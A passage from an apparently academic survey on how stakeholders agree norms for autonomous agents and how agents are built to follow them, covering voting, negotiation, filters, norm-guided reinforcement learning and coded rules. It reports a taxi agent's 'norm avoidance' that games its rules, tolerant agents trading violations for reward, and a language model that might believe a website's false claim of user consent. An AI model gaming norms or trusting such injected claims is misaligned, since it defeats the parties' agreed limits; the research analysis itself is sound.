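Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights of all 1.3 million models in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult each one. The car uses the averaged weights only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. It then scores its remaining options and takes the one with the highest score. The researchers prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the averaged model, because the top-scoring option also wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never counts added support against an option.

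A test on 3,000 dilemmas compared the averaged model with a count over a sample of the individual voter models. The two chose the same option in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with using the separate voter models, but the test did not measure whether those models match the voters or whether the choices are right. Each voter had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the fitted models produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using such data as a benchmark because this substitutes survey answers for moral facts.

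The 23 weights are an odd form for an explicit agreement, because stakeholders cannot attach an exception to a weight or trace it to the party that asked for it. Some of the weights concern gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether these traits should decide who lives. They would like to add legal and ethical principles over time and use the vote only where the principles give no answer.

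The method looks more convincing on a small scale. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisation receives each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

### What averaging does to a minority

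Averaged weights have a less visible problem. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights. Each set can be pictured as an arrow for which only direction matters, and the angle between the two arrows measures how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on about half of all pairs of outcomes.

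One might expect a minority of 30% to win 30% of the disputes. It wins fewer, and its share falls as the groups move apart. Working out their model for a 30% minority gives these figures:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

That assumes the groups report their weights truthfully. If they can misreport them, the majority can always cancel the minority's influence. In the 90-degree case, the majority reports an arrow about 25 degrees off its true direction, on the side away from the minority, and the average then points exactly where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the game has a stable outcome (one in which neither group gains by changing its report). If the groups are close in size and almost opposed,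 there is no stable outcome, and each keeps changing its false report in response to the other's.

The obvious fixes have their own drawbacks. Using the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reason to lie in this model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and using that person's weights also removes the reason to lie, and it lets the minority win in proportion to its size. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. It resembles the lottery for autonomous cars, but it chooses whose weights to use rather than who is harmed.

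Feffer and colleagues say that assuming two perfectly uniform groups is a simplification. Visitors to a website about imaginary crashes also seem unlikely to have worked out how to shift an average. The few dozen voters at a food charity have much more reason to do so, because they know one another and live with the result.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 a group from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, put norms for a chatbot to a vote. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed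 duplicates, nonsense and off-topic statements, which left 275.

They did not choose the winners by simple majority. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement s by multiplying its support in the two:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off for group-aware consensus (GAC) was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. If 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement, nearly four in five people agree with it overall, but it scores 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5) and fails.

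*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That undersells it, since each of the two groups can block what the other wants. But the protection covers only groups that the software finds in the votes. People who use a screen reader may be scattered across both groups, and then a statement that all of them reject can still pass easily. (As it happens, the public did endorse a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list had lacked.)

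The next step changed the norms more than the voting did. The training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare two answers and prefer the one that better fits a principle. So the researchers rewrote "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned an obligation the chatbot could meet or breach into a standard for comparing answers. They also dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", the norm on which the smart speaker's stakeholders disagree, because a chatbot cannot report anything.

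The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
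| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | lower in all nine categories | higher in all nine |

The public's model was no less capable than the other model and showed less bias. Raters slightly preferred the other model on harmlessness, but the difference was barely significant.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) still described that question as uninvestigated. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants had judged each statement separately, so the vote gave the norms no order of priority.

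### Public input since 2025

More recent exercises ask people to judge examples and explain their reasons. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, each of whom ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained the rankings. To compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. The participants, who did not read the document, agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

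Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, so the public was consulted but did not make the decisions. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, and also notes that participants judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another.

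The 80% figure also depends on which model is the ranker. OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves a good deal open to interpretation, so a different model might interpret the same sentence differently. A participant may therefore disagree with the ranker because they dislike the norm, or only because the ranker misinterpreted it.

In a follow-up, *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues collected the values behind people's preferences as explicit scoring rules that anyone can inspect. Scores built from these rules predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. Such a rule is closer to a norm than a bare ranking is, because a stakeholder can read it and object to it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses principles that 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote for a language model in their own words, in two to five sentences each. The instructions invited them to say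 how the model should adapt to different contexts, so they could state conditions and exceptions, which an "agree" button does not allow. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), algorithms wrote two constitutions, and 101 people judged either the whole documents or single principles from them. Participants said whether they liked each one for themselves and whether it would suit the US population. The two answers can differ, as the buyers of self-driving cars showed.

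### Three parties and one threat

Voting on norms one at a time has a deeper problem that adding participants will not fix. Suppose the three parties agree that the smart speaker should report a recording if and only if there is a threat and the threat is credible. They then vote on a particular recording.

| Party | There is a threat | It is credible | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | yes | yes | yes |
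| Household | yes | no | no |
| Manufacturer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each party's positions are consistent, but the group's positions contradict one another. Most parties hold that there is a threat, most hold that it is credible, and all accept the rule that a credible threat must be reported, yet most vote against reporting.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that this is not a quirk of majority voting. Their theorem concerns any group that has to judge at least two independent statements, a compound of them such as "both are true", and the negations of all these. No procedure can then meet four conditions at once:

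- **Universal domain.** It accepts any combination of views, as long as each party's own views are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping the parties' views around makes no difference to the result.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a statement depends only on the parties' judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgements are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

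To escape, the parties must give up one of the four.

| Way out | Condition given up | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | systematicity | reports, although two of the three parties are against it |
| Vote only on "report it" | completeness, which is part of collective rationality | stays silent, with no agreed reason |
| Adopt only what all accept | completeness | has the rule but no verdict |
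| Let one party decide | anonymity | follows that party |
| Rely on the parties' views lining up | universal domain | gets no consistent majority verdict here |

Majority voting gives consistent results when the parties can be lined up so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side and all who reject it are on the other. Discussion may bring the parties closer to such an order, but it is not guaranteed to.

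A very high threshold can also prevent contradictions. If more than three quarters of the voters accept each of four statements, at least one voter accepts all four. That voter's views are consistent, so the statements cannot contradict one another. With three parties, however, this threshold requires unanimity.

Voting on the premises is the best choice for an agent that has to explain itself, because the speaker can give two agreed facts and an agreed rule as its reasons. But it also gives stakeholders a reason to lie. The household believes there is a threat but does not want the recording reported. If it votes "no" on the threat, that premise fails by two votes to one and the speaker stays silent, as the household wanted.

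### Offers and concessions in Nova

Stakeholders can vote on norms as written, or negotiate by changing the wording until both parties find it acceptable. *NOVA* (Aydoğan and colleagues, 2021) describes software that negotiates norms this way. Munindar Singh, who designed the directed norms for the ocean observatory, co-wrote the paper.

In Nova, each offer is a set of norms. Each side has values, such as patient safety, privacy or national security, and judges an offer by how well it promotes them. An agent that dislikes an offer uses revision rules to change it and sends back the new version. The agent reasons with an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how concepts are related, such as that a fall is a kind of emergency.

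Consider a constructed negotiation over a home camera. The manufacturer cares about safety and the household about privacy.

1. The manufacturer proposes that the camera may send it all recordings.
2. The household replies with a prohibition on sending any.
3. The manufacturer concedes most of its demand and asks only for recordings of emergencies.
4. The household narrows "emergencies" to "falls", and the manufacturer accepts.

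The household gives up its absolute ban and the manufacturer gives up most of its data, but each keeps most of what it values. A vote between the opening positions could not have produced the norm about falls, since nobody had proposed it. The values help here because each side can use them to work out which concessions matter little. For example, a manufacturer that wants recordings for safety loses little by giving up those of an ordinary evening in the living room.

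Aydoğan and colleagues had people negotiate against the Nova agent and against a baseline strategy. The pairs reached better agreements in less time with Nova. Participants also found the negotiation more collaborative and transparent, though that effect was large only in some settings. The study shows that people can bargain over norms with a program and prefer one that reasons about values. However, each negotiation involved only one person and one program, which is much easier than negotiating among a regulator, a manufacturer and a household, and the participants did not have to live with the result.

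### A drone that renegotiates in flight

Nova's parties finish negotiating before the system goes into service. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that negotiation should continue while a system runs. People's ethical preferences change with the setting and over time, it argues, so no list fixed at design time will stay acceptable. It criticizes SLEEC rules for the same reason.

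One example is a drone that monitors the environment and can change its route, its sensors and how often it collects data. More frequent flights give better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people who live nearby. The acceptable level of disturbance may depend on the season, and the acceptable level of intrusion may depend on whether the drone is over houses or a nature reserve.

Autili and colleagues divide the drone's norms in two, following the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hard ethics covers law, regulation and safety, such as airspace rules, and is not negotiable. Soft ethics covers the choices left within those limits, such as how to trade data quality against privacy. At design time, engineers would write only the hard constraints and what Autili and colleagues call meta-requirements for how the drone learns about preferences, detects conflicts and revises its conduct. The engineers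 would leave everything else as "empty slots".

Suppose a village holds a festival on a day when the conservation agency wants a drone to fly low over the river. The drone, or programs that represent the agency and the villagers, might settle on a plan in which the drone flies higher and uses a lower-resolution camera over the houses, then flies low further upstream. The drone would record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind the decision so that an auditor could check it later.

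How the parties would reach that compromise remains open. Existing negotiation software is mostly built to negotiate prices, and even the systems that handle privacy tend to exchange personal data for money. Privacy and the breeding success of herons have no common unit of value. Autili and colleagues ask how to guarantee that a negotiation over such things ends, how to include people whom the drone affects but who take no part, and how to stop someone from manipulating it with false feedback. They say they offer a research agenda and no concrete solution.

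Empty slots also weaken the checks before deployment. A program such as LEGOS-SLEEC can look for conflicts among the hard constraints, but it cannot check a norm that the parties have not yet agreed on. The parties would be approving a procedure and trusting it to produce tolerable norms. The villagers would need more trust than the agency, since the agency probably owns the drone.

A much simpler approach, which Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed in 2025, is for an agent whose norms conflict to consult the person it is dealing with. A care robot could explain a conflict between privacy and safety to its user and let them choose. This takes a few seconds and requires no model of anyone's values. The user may also know something that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, for instance that the smoke the robot detected comes from burnt toast.

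Asking the user works for conflicts that concern only the user. The person in the room cannot waive a duty that the robot owes to the neighbours, and an unconscious person cannot answer, which was the problem with the care robot's rule about falls. Frequent questions would also tire people, who may then agree to anything. Asking only the people present gives them power over those who are absent.

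### Estimating what the parties would agree to

When an agent can't ask people, it might work out what they would say. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that an act is right if it fits terms the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Because actual agreement among many people is slow and expensive, Levine and colleagues propose that an agent approximate it with shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort. "Resource-rational" means that the agent spends its effort where it matters most.

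Suppose the smart speaker hears a dinner guest say something alarming. The easiest method is to apply a familiar rule, such as not repeating private conversations, assuming that people settled on it for good reasons. If the case is unusual and the stakes are high, the agent can look for an option that the household, the guest and the police would all accept.

People often act on an estimate of what others would agree to. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire doesn't wait for permission, because they are sure the neighbour would give it. Estimation also includes parties that voting and bargaining leave out. The dinner guest will never attend a negotiation about somebody else's speaker, but an agent can still consider the guest's likely objections. Estimation can also be used in cases that nobody anticipated when writing the norms, where SLEEC rules and the Jiminy advisor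 help least.

The objection is that nobody consented. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this point in 1973 against John Rawls's theory of justice, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If the guest would have agreed, that may be a good reason to think the speaker acted decently. It does not mean the guest agreed, and the guest may be annoyed to learn that a machine decided the matter on their behalf. A contractualist can reply that the imagined agreement was only ever meant as a test of fairness. That is a reasonable answer in philosophy. It is less comforting when the manufacturer, who has a stake in the result, also builds the program that does the imagining. (Whether even real agreement gives norms authority is a separate matter.)

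The estimate may also be wrong, as the voting experiments suggest. The Moral Machine system already simulates its voters, because in an emergency it relies on a model of each person. Even the careful version at the food charity, fitted to as many as 100 answers from people who knew the subject well, got about one choice in ten wrong, and it was only predicting one person's choice between two options. Predicting where three parties would end up after an argument must be harder, because people change their minds when they hear one another. Newer models may well do better than these simple formulas, but the way to find out is to have real stakeholders negotiate the same cases and compare the results.

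### Cost, lying and minorities

| Method | Cost to the parties | Reward for misreporting | Protection of minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged votes | minutes per person | high if people know how others will vote | weak: less than their share |
| Group-aware votes | under an hour per person, plus editing | moderate: a false "disagree" can block a statement | strong for groups that the software finds, none for the rest |
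| Bargaining | high, and rises with every party | high: parties exaggerate what a concession costs them | strong if they can afford to refuse |
| Simulation | almost none | none in the moment, some for whoever supplies the data | depends on how well the model knows them |

The entries are judgements, since no study has compared the four on the same norms.

Bargaining gives minorities a veto, since nothing passes without their consent, but the veto protects them less the more they stand to lose if the talks fail. A person who cannot live at home without a care robot needs an agreement far more than the robot's manufacturer does, and will give way on privacy to get one. Under voting, that person would still have a vote, however much they needed an agreement.

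In a simulation, nobody consults the parties during the decision, so they can neither lie nor correct the agent's model of them. That model will probably be least accurate for the people about whom the agent has the least data. Unlike a minority that has lost a vote, these people may not know that the decision went against them.

Whether stakeholders can negotiate the norms or have to vote on them often depends on how many there are. A household, a manufacturer and a regulator can negotiate the priority norms for a speaker before it goes on sale. Millions of road users cannot negotiate with one another, but they can vote, preferably on readable norms and with some version of the group veto. They will also have to vote on which norms take priority over others, a step that Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both left out.

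## How is an agent built to follow the agreement?

Once the parties have agreed on their norms, engineers can put them in a filter outside the agent, feed them into its moral reasoning, write them into its program, or use them to train it. Norms kept outside the agent are easy to inspect and replace, but the agent cannot take them into account when it plans. Training lets the norms shape the agent's plans from the first step, though people cannot read the learned norms directly.

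### A filter on the agent's actions

The best-known filter is the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described in 2009 for armed military robots. The robot's ordinary software proposes actions, and the governor blocks any that break the rules. The robot does no moral reasoning, so Liao and colleagues class it as an implicit ethical agent. They also note that only one stakeholder assesses the actions in Arkin's design.

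A Jiminy can serve as the governor and apply the norms of several stakeholders. The agent's planner sends it a list of possible actions. The Jiminy first tests whether the situation is morally sensitive, and it constrains the agent's choice only if it is.

Alcaraz doubts that this test can save much work, because it is unclear how a Jiminy could recognise a sensitive situation without starting to reason about it. He also worries about running heavy computations on board. That worry may be partly exaggerated, since his own program took six milliseconds on average to find the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments. That time does not include building the arguments from sensor data.

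Filters suit prohibitions better than obligations, because blocking one action does not make the agent take another. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes a filter called the normative supervisor that can also enforce obligations. Suppose the care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The robot can take only one action at a time, so the supervisor can make it call by blocking every other action. If every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor allows those that break the least. When an obligation has a deadline, an engineer must also decide when to start blocking other actions, since a robot with two minutes to call may reasonably spend the first minute helping the user to the door.

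Filters also act late. In Neufeld's example, a car follows a road that runs through private land it may not enter. The filter stops the car only at the boundary, so it has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. Alcaraz points to a worse possibility, in which every step is permitted until the agent reaches a position where all its remaining actions break a norm.

Liao and colleagues consider giving users an off switch that would disconnect the Jiminy but leave the agent running, free to take any action. This would help if a faulty Jiminy blocked everything, but it would also let one stakeholder cancel the norms of all the others. For example, a household that disliked the norm about reporting threats could turn off the Jiminy.

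### An adviser to an agent with its own ethics

For an agent that does its own moral reasoning, Liao and colleagues suggest two ways of attaching a Jiminy.

In one arrangement, the agent hands certain kinds of decision to the Jiminy. A care robot might use its own judgement about how firmly to encourage someone to eat, but leave every decision about calling for help to the Jiminy. The Jiminy acts as a governor in those situations, and the agent's own moral reasoning plays no part. The parties have to agree in advance which situations these are, and the agent has to recognise them correctly.

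In the other arrangement, the agent's ethical reasoner joins the Jiminy as an additional stakeholder. It supplies norms, but other stakeholders' arguments may defeat its own. Its norms could also change a dispute between other stakeholders by completing one side's argument, as the manufacturer's norm about registration completed the law's argument about data protection. The manufacturer would benefit most from this arrangement, because it builds the agent and would in effect supply two sets of norms.

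Both arrangements keep the agreement in a separate component. The second also requires the agent to state its ethics as norms, which an agent that learned from examples may be unable to do. Liao and colleagues leave that problem open because the solution depends on what the agent can do.

### Rules as layers of a program

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* that engineers have tools for writing and checking SLEEC rules but little help in programming a robot to follow them. Their approach, CO-SLEEC, uses context-oriented programming, in which a procedure has several versions and the program switches between them as circumstances change. Each set of circumstances has its own layer of code.

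The healthcare robot's rule about opening the curtains shows how this works:

| Part of the rule | Part of the program |
|---|---|
| when the user asks for open curtains | an event that starts the procedure |
| open them | the basic version |
| unless the user is undressed; then refuse and explain | the version in layer 1 |
| unless the user is distressed; then warn the user and open them | the version in layer 2 |

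One component monitors the user's state, and another activates the matching layer. When the user asks for open curtains, the robot runs whichever version is active. Casadei and colleagues built these components for ROS, a widely used framework for robot software.

They define the active layer twice, and the definitions differ. In words, the active clause is the last one whose condition holds. In their formula, clause *i* is active only if its own condition and all the earlier ones hold and the next one does not:

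C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

| User | Robot's response by the sentence | Robot's response by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| dressed and calm | opens the curtains | opens the curtains |
| undressed and calm | refuses and explains | refuses and explains |
| undressed and distressed | warns, then opens them | warns, then opens them |
| dressed and distressed | warns, then opens them | opens them without a warning |

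The difference between the two definitions matters little here. But if the last clause had the robot fetch a carer, a distressed user who was dressed would get a carer under only one of them.

CO-SLEEC's software reads the SLEEC rules directly, so nobody has to copy their conditions into the program by hand. But a programmer still writes each version of the procedure, and could label one "refuse and explain" without making the robot explain anything. Casadei and colleagues report no tests with a robot or with users.

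### Penalties that come from a theorem prover

Many agents learn their behaviour instead of following a written program. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to estimate how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Engineers can discourage bad behaviour with negative rewards, but they have to decide which actions to penalise.

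Assigning penalties by hand is difficult even for a traffic-light law. Neufeld considers a law that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. The law also needs two constitutive norms, one that counts turning right as proceeding and one that counts moving within a metre of another object as unsafe. An engineer would have to work through every combination.

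In norm-guided reinforcement learning, a theorem prover does this work. At each step, a program translates the observed facts and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, which can represent rules with exceptions. The agent then receives a second reward for each action *a* in situation *s*:

- *p*, a negative number, if the prover can show that *a* is forbidden in *s*
- 0 otherwise

For each action, the agent keeps one running estimate of the expected task reward and another of the expected penalties for breaking norms. The penalty estimate covers future breaches as well as immediate ones, so the agent can learn to avoid the private road before reaching the boundary.

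The engineer still has to combine the two estimates. Alcaraz gives figures for a taxi whose customer is waiting nearby. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi is not allowed to stop on the road because there is a parking space close by.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

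One method subtracts a fixed amount *w* for each violation. Stopping on the road then scores 100 − *w*, so the taxi obeys the law only if *w* is greater than 40. The other method first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest reward, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty *p* does not affect which behaviour breaks the norms least, since doubling every penalty leaves the order unchanged. An engineer does not need to tune *p*, but one who adds the estimates together still has to find a large enough *w*. Alcaraz therefore recommends ranking them instead of adding them. If the possible reward has no limit, an agent that can trade violations against reward may find a violation whose reward exceeds any fixed penalty.

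### A benevolent Pac-Man

Neufeld tested the method on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a board of 15 squares. Pac-Man wins 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches him. After eating a special pellet, he can also eat the ghost for 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the norms prohibit eating blue ghosts without stating that ban directly.

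The baseline was an ordinary learning agent that learned only from points. The norm-guided agents learned from the points and the norms together, and both ways of combining the estimates gave the same results. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games, with and without the normative supervisor as a filter.

| Trained on | Filter in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
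|---|---|---|---|---|
| points only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| points only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| points and norms | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| points and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone made the agent harmless but nearly useless, because it blocked moves the agent had learned to rely on without training it to use others. Training alone cut the number of ghosts eaten by five sixths, but the agent still ate one about every seven games. Combining the filter with training gave the best score and almost perfect compliance. Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accident, when he ran into it just as he swallowed the pellet.

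The agent that followed the norms also won more games than the baseline. The baseline earned about 170 points a game from ghosts, which kept its average score up despite fewer wins.

In another test, Neufeld added a norm that permits Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. The norm-guided agents then matched the unfiltered baseline exactly on every measure, so the permission worked as an exception without anyone adjusting a penalty by hand. This is good evidence that the written norms controlled what the agents learned, although a board of 15 squares is much simpler than a street or a home.

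The method handles fallback duties badly. Suppose the device that records visitors can tell the visitor, delete the recording or keep it. It ought to tell the visitor, and if it does not, it ought to delete the recording. Because the device can take only one action at a time, the duty to tell forbids both of the others. The prover therefore treats deleting and keeping as equally forbidden, with the same penalty for each. An agent that does not tell the visitor has no normative reason to delete the recording, so its choice depends on the reward for its task. If the manufacturer rewards the device for collecting data, the device will keep the recording. Neufeld suggests penalties that grow with how much of the norms an action breaks, but does not know whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without further help from the supervisor.

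### Training a taxi with its stakeholders' arguments

Neufeld's agents learn from a single set of norms. In a dissertation presented in March 2026, Alcaraz combines this kind of learning with the Jiminy advisor so that several stakeholders can influence the penalties. He calls the result π-NoCCHIO.

The stakeholders' avatars no longer argue about what the agent should do. They argue about whether each norm applies in the situation the agent has just reached. For each norm, the program takes these steps:

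1. It translates the situation into facts, such as "on the road" or "in the city".
2. Each avatar uses the facts to build arguments for or against an exception.
3. The program combines the arguments in one graph and computes the grounded extension. If that leaves the norm undecided, a priority order among the parties can break the tie.
4. If the norm stands and the agent has not complied, the agent receives −1. Otherwise it receives 0.

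For example, a taxi stops on a city road to pick up a customer. The norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt, and the avatar for law enforcement replies that a nearby car park has free spaces. That defeats the exemption, and the taxi receives −1.

Because the avatars judge an action after the agent takes it, they don't have to predict its consequences. The agent learns those consequences by experience, which addresses the complaint that filters act too late.

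Alcaraz tested two versions of the agent in simulated towns on a 10-by-10 grid. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The strict version always minimises violations first. The tolerant version accepts a set number of expected violations if doing so gains reward. In the first two towns, each version trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes.

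| Town | Special feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | every step costs points | reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | waiting is free until a passenger is on board | 140.5 out of a possible 140.5 |
| Taxi-C | an operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | the agent obeys the operator |
| Taxi-D | a short cut crosses the pavement | only the tolerant version takes it, at the cost of one violation |

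The agents clearly learned the norms. But Alcaraz compared the two versions only with each other, not with Neufeld's agent, a simple filter, or an agent without norms in the same towns, so we can't tell how much the avatars' arguments add.

The agent got a perfect score in Taxi-B by learning to wait for evening so that it could drive fast. The norms let a taxi speed if it has a passenger on board in the evening, because it then counts as late. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, because the agent breaks no norm but arranges to be in a situation where the norm does not apply. The maximum score of 140.5 already includes this behavior, since a taxi loses a whole point for each slow step and half a point for each fast one, so one that never sped could not reach a total ending in .5.

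A different problem with the tolerant version is that it may break a norm the parties agreed to without exceptions, such as "never drive on the pavement", in return for a higher reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. The strict agent takes the first, but an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 takes the second. The designer sets the tolerance without input from the avatars.

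After training, engineers can remove the avatars from the taxi. This keeps the manufacturer's norms private, and investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms applied. Alcaraz thinks investigators should need something like a search warrant to do this. But the taxi in service carries no readable agreement, and a user who asks why it refused to stop will get only two estimated numbers. An operator can switch a norm on or off if the engineers included that option in training, but the taxi cannot follow a new norm without retraining.

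### Norm documents and coded rules for language models

Developers of agents that run on language models have the same choice between training and filtering. They can write the norms in ordinary language and train the model to follow them, as Anthropic did with the constitutions that Huang and colleagues compared. OpenAI's Model Spec is also a prose document. Developers can instead write rules that separate code enforces while the agent runs.

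*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and an enforcement step, such as asking the user to confirm or making the agent re-examine what it has done. Its developers wrote it for agents that run code, control robots or drive cars, and tested it on three datasets. They argue that an agent can drift from the behaviour its makers expect if nothing actively constrains it while it runs.

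One of their examples concerns payments. In outline, such a rule might look like this, with an amount chosen for illustration:

```
trigger      the agent is about to make a payment
condition    the amount is more than 200 euros
enforcement  ask the user to confirm
```

A norm document might instead contain the sentence "Ask the user before making a large payment." Some constructed cases show how the two would differ:

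| Case | Sentence in a norm document | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| one payment of €250 | the model probably asks | the agent always asks |
| five payments of €50 for one purchase | the model may treat them as one large payment | the agent never asks |
| a website claims that the user has already agreed | the model may believe it | the agent still asks |
| €250 for an urgent taxi to hospital | the model may pay at once | the agent waits for an answer |

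A coded rule is reliable when a program can recognise the situation exactly. It fails when the agent can reach the same result in a way that doesn't match the rule's trigger, such as splitting a payment or using a shop's website instead of the payment tool. A rule written as a sentence can cover these cases, but only if the model interprets it as the parties intended.

Coded rules are also easier to audit. An auditor can use the agent's log to check whether it asked for confirmation every time a payment exceeded €200. If the rule applies to "large" payments instead, the auditor can't tell whether the agent recognised all of them, because the parties never settled what "large" means.

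A developer can use the document to guide the agent's planning and a few coded rules to stop the actions that would do most harm. The Pac-Man results favour this combination, although the game is much simpler. Rules that make the agent re-examine its own steps fall between the two, because code triggers the check but finding a problem depends on the model.

### A call for help that comes a minute late

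An engineer can also check a finished design against the rules before the agent goes into service. Calinescu and colleagues do this for the care robot with RoboChart, a language for drawing robot designs as diagrams. A tool translates both the diagram and the SLEEC rules into the notation tock-CSP, then searches for anything the robot could do that the rules don't allow.

A robot does many things that no rule mentions, so a comparison of its design with the rules cannot require them to match event for event. The comparison also has to treat sensing differently from acting. For example, a rule about high temperatures does not require the robot to have a thermometer if it can get the temperature from another source.

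In the example, the designers accidentally gave the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The tool found a sequence of events in which the robot tells the user that it is time to eat and, a minute later, goes to fetch the ingredients.

| Minutes after the robot finds the user | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | it finds the user on the floor and carries on with its task |
| 3 | it abandons the ingredients |
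| 4 | the deadline for calling help passes |
| 5 | it registers that the user assents, and calls |

The designers could easily overlook this fault, since the robot does call for help and the user does agree to it. The call comes two minutes after the robot abandons its task. To correct the fault, the robot has to drop the ingredients within two minutes of finding the user, unless the designers can shorten the delay before the call.

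Calinescu and colleagues checked this design against R3, the original rule about falls, although they had already replaced it with R3'. The result for this sequence is the same under both rules, because each requires a call within four minutes when the user assents. But if the user is unconscious, a robot that never calls would pass under R3 and fail under R3'. A certificate that a robot "complies with its rules" therefore means little unless it specifies the version of the rules.

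Such a check covers the design, not the physical robot. Other tools can generate code from a verified diagram, which reduces the risk of programming errors. But the proof still assumes that the camera detects a person on the floor and that the software interprets the user's answer correctly. Somebody also has to decide how often the robot should ask for consent again, because consent may last for days or weeks while the robot updates its information about its surroundings several times a second.

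### The guardrail that lost a condition

Calinescu and colleagues also plan a guardrail that checks the care robot's proposed actions against the rules while the robot runs. They had just added the measure userResponsive to R3' so that the robot would call for help when the user could not answer, but their description of the guardrail omits this measure. As they describe it, the guardrail prevents a call after a fall unless the user assents, with an exception for a smoke alarm.

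| State of the user | R3' | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|
| assents | the robot must call within 4 minutes | the robot may call |
| responds and refuses | no call for 1 minute | no call, with no time limit |
| does not respond | the robot must call within 4 minutes | no call |

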